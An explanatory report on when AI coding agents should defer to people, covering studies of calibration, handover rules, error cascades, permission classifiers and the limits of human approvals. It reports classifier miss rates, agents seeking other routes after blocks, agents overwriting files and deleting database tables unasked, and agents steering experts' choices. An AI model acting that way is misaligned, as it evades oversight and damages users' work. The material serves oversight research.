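Even a perfect estimate of the system's chance of failure may not be enough to decide when to ask, because the person may fail too. The formula for fallible reviewers used the person's average error rate, e, but the actual rate varies from case to case. Suppose the invoice system has a 60% chance of coding either of two invoices correctly. The first is in an unfamiliar format that a clerk can read easily, so the clerk errs only 2% of the time. The second omits the building where the work was done, so the clerk errs 40% of the time. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, acting alone costs $40 on average for either invoice. Asking costs $7 for the first and $45 for the second, so the system should ask only about the first, although it is equally confident about both.

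Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for language-model agents, mostly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's work to a certain point, then tried each option: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit. This let them compare the outcomes of all three, whereas ordinary records show only what happened after the option somebody chose.

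Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to the expert was the best option 46% of the time. Quitting was best 48% of the time, because the agent was heading for failure and help would have been wasted. Recalibrating the confidence scores didn't improve decisions, even though it cut one score's average calibration error from 46 percentage points to less than one. This kind of recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so once the threshold is adjusted to match, the same cases go to the expert.

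The monitor worked better when the researchers trained it to predict how well things would go if the expert took over, instead of whether the agent would fail. Both versions used the same inputs and the same type of model. On a scale where success is worth about 1 and quitting 0, the version that predicted failure fell short of the best choice by 0.51 on average, while the version that predicted how well the expert would do fell short by 0.09.

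The researchers then ran 300 new tasks with a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, as the helper.

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| When handing over looks worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

With the better rule, the agent asked for less help and got more done. But the helper was a model, and human helpers may fail in different places. The benefit was also much smaller on simulated science tasks and mathematics problems, and it could have been zero on factual questions.

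### Does calibration limit the cost?

Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for asking. In this design, a small model estimates its chance of success as it writes, and hands the task to a larger model if the estimate drops too low. Shaikh proves that

extra cost per task ≤ L × (average gap between estimated and true chance of success),

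where L is the cost of a wrong answer and the "true" chance is the best estimate that anyone could make from the same signals. The threshold must be the point at which continuing and handing over cost the same. If a wrong answer costs $100 and the estimates are off by 0.03 on average, imperfect estimates add at most $3 per task.

The proof assumes that the helper has the same chance of success on every task. Under that assumption, the small model's risk of failure is enough to decide when to ask, and the two papers agree. They differ only when the helper can't do some of the tasks either. Shaikh acknowledges this limit, and it shows up in the paper's own test. A small coding model and a larger one each attempted 257 short programming tasks, and automatic tests checked the results. The small model failed 97 tasks. The larger one solved 54 of those, so even a perfect forecast of the small model's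 failures would have sent the larger model 43 tasks it couldn't do.

Ordinary calibration isn't quite enough for the proof, either. The system that scored every invoice 0.80 was calibrated, but if the signals showed that half the invoices were certain to be right and the other half had a 60% chance, every estimate was off by 0.20. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It penalises both miscalibration and ignoring useful signals.

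In the coding test, a simple classifier estimated the chance of success from running averages of the token probabilities. Given one task that the small model would solve and one that it would fail, the finished classifier gave the solvable one the higher score about 76% of the time. Early on, it did little better than chance. For a while midway through, token probabilities did not predict success at all, because the model gave high probabilities to the tokens in some wrong programs and low probabilities to those in some correct ones.

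The scores were still useful. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average less than a third of the way through. Together they solved 74.7% of tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. The pair produced slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have by itself, because the small model abandoned so many failing attempts. The token count overstates the saving, since each token from the larger model takes more computation.

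Shaikh also simulated how confident errors affect the request rate. When 30% of the tasks that were going to fail produced the same signals as successes, requests fell from 47% of tasks to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The drop in requests would have looked like improvement to anyone who wasn't also measuring accuracy.

### When to hand control back

The studies so far treat each decision to ask separately, but an agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes. If a coding agent misreads a test result, it may edit the wrong file and then misread the new result too. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use a model in which every error raises the expected rate of further errors for a while:

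current error rate = base rate + what remains of the effect of each past error.

Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error raises the expected rate by 1.5 errors per hour, an increase that halves every 20 minutes. Just after an error, the expected rate is 2 per hour. If human control is worthwhile only when the rate is above 1 per hour, a person should take over after an error and hand the work back after about half an hour without another. After two errors in quick succession, the wait is about 50 minutes. The work may look fine well before then, so its current state isn't enough to decide when the agent should resume working alone.

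Yan and colleagues checked the idea against logs of coding agents. A model with a memory of recent errors predicted the next ones better than a model without it on 78 sessions set aside for testing. The test is exploratory, with only 52 errors and provisional labels, but 950 runs on other tasks gave a similar result.

The results on handing over control come from a simulation, in which a learned policy that switched between human and AI control did better overall than either alone. How long people stayed in control depended heavily on the cost of their work. In runs that started with the AI in charge, raising that cost from 25% below normal to 25% above cut the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7%, although the AI was no better.

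The model assumes that the supervisor sees every error promptly. If nobody is checking, the agent may go half an hour without a reported error while still making mistakes.

### Fewer prompts from the same agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how far practice is from these designs. In its original default mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. A fixed rule about the type of action triggers these requests, however confident the agent is. The agent can also ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that it did so in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, mostly by correcting it once it had finished. Some of them had presumably changed their minds, but people evidently correct the agent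 far more often than it asks for clarification.

Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but interrupt it more often. Anthropic cautions that part of this may come from users changing the default setting, which required them to approve every action, to suit their preferences. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

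Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends fewer actions for approval. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without any check, because reading changes nothing and users can reverse the edits. The classifier described earlier screens most other actions in two stages. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a second stage reasons about the blocked actions and allows some of them. Anthropic reports error rates for both stages.

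| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach let through | Invented data leaks let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. That may be worthwhile if constant false alarms would lead users to turn off the checks. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking a person. This fallback is a crude version of the rule that Yan and colleagues propose.

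Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The prompts now go to a classifier instead of a person, so the time between interruptions could increase without the agent becoming more competent.

Some evidence suggests that safety didn't suffer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and another AI model graded the harm.

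### What an approval proves

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but an approval doesn't always show that the action was right. This limits the value of approvals as a measure of the agent's performance and as training data. Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, already uses a developer's approvals, rejections and edits to learn how often to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes the design but leaves tests with developers to future work.

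In the experiment with paid testers, people approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. This gives a rough idea of how much an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that people approve 98% of the safe ones. About 88 of every 10,000 approved commands would then be dangerous, compared with 100 of every 10,000 unreviewed commands. An agent that treated every approval as correct would learn that those 88 were safe. If reviewers caught 95% of dangerous commands, only about five of every 10,000 approved commands would be dangerous.

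A rejection is stronger evidence than an approval. With the same figures, it raises the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 6%. People also seem to review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so approval of a plan is probably better evidence than approval of a command.

Even a careful reader can't always tell what a command will do. In one example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. In another, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both because the user had asked for those commands. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver what changed. In the database example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20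 KB, which was enough reason to block the command. These are only two cases, but the method adds only about half a second to each allowed command.

Approval is even weaker evidence when the agent has recommended a choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly picked which option the agent would recommend, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, they would choose it about half the time. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such questions often have several reasonable answers. But an agent trained on their choices would mostly be learning its own suggestions.

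### What would settle the question

Researchers can test this well with software agents, because they can copy an agent's files and replay its work from any point. They would take an agent that has learned from people's corrections for several months, and a copy saved before it began, and give both the same tasks, including some of a kind that neither had trained on. Neither would get a hint about its accuracy. The researchers would then find each moment when the old version asked for help and the new one didn't, and replay it with the old version alone, the new version alone, and the new version with a person's answer.

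Suppose there are 200 such moments, and the old version would have completed the task on its own from 150 of them. The invented results below would justify different decisions.

| New version alone | New version with a person's answer | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 188 | 190 | More competent, and right to stop asking |
| 150 | 190 | Only more confident, and should still ask |
| 150 | 152 | Only more confident, but asking would hardly help |

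Automatic tests could check many of the results, and people who hadn't seen the agent's own account of its work would have to judge the rest. The researchers would also have to check for side effects such as the deleted tables, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage that nobody approved.
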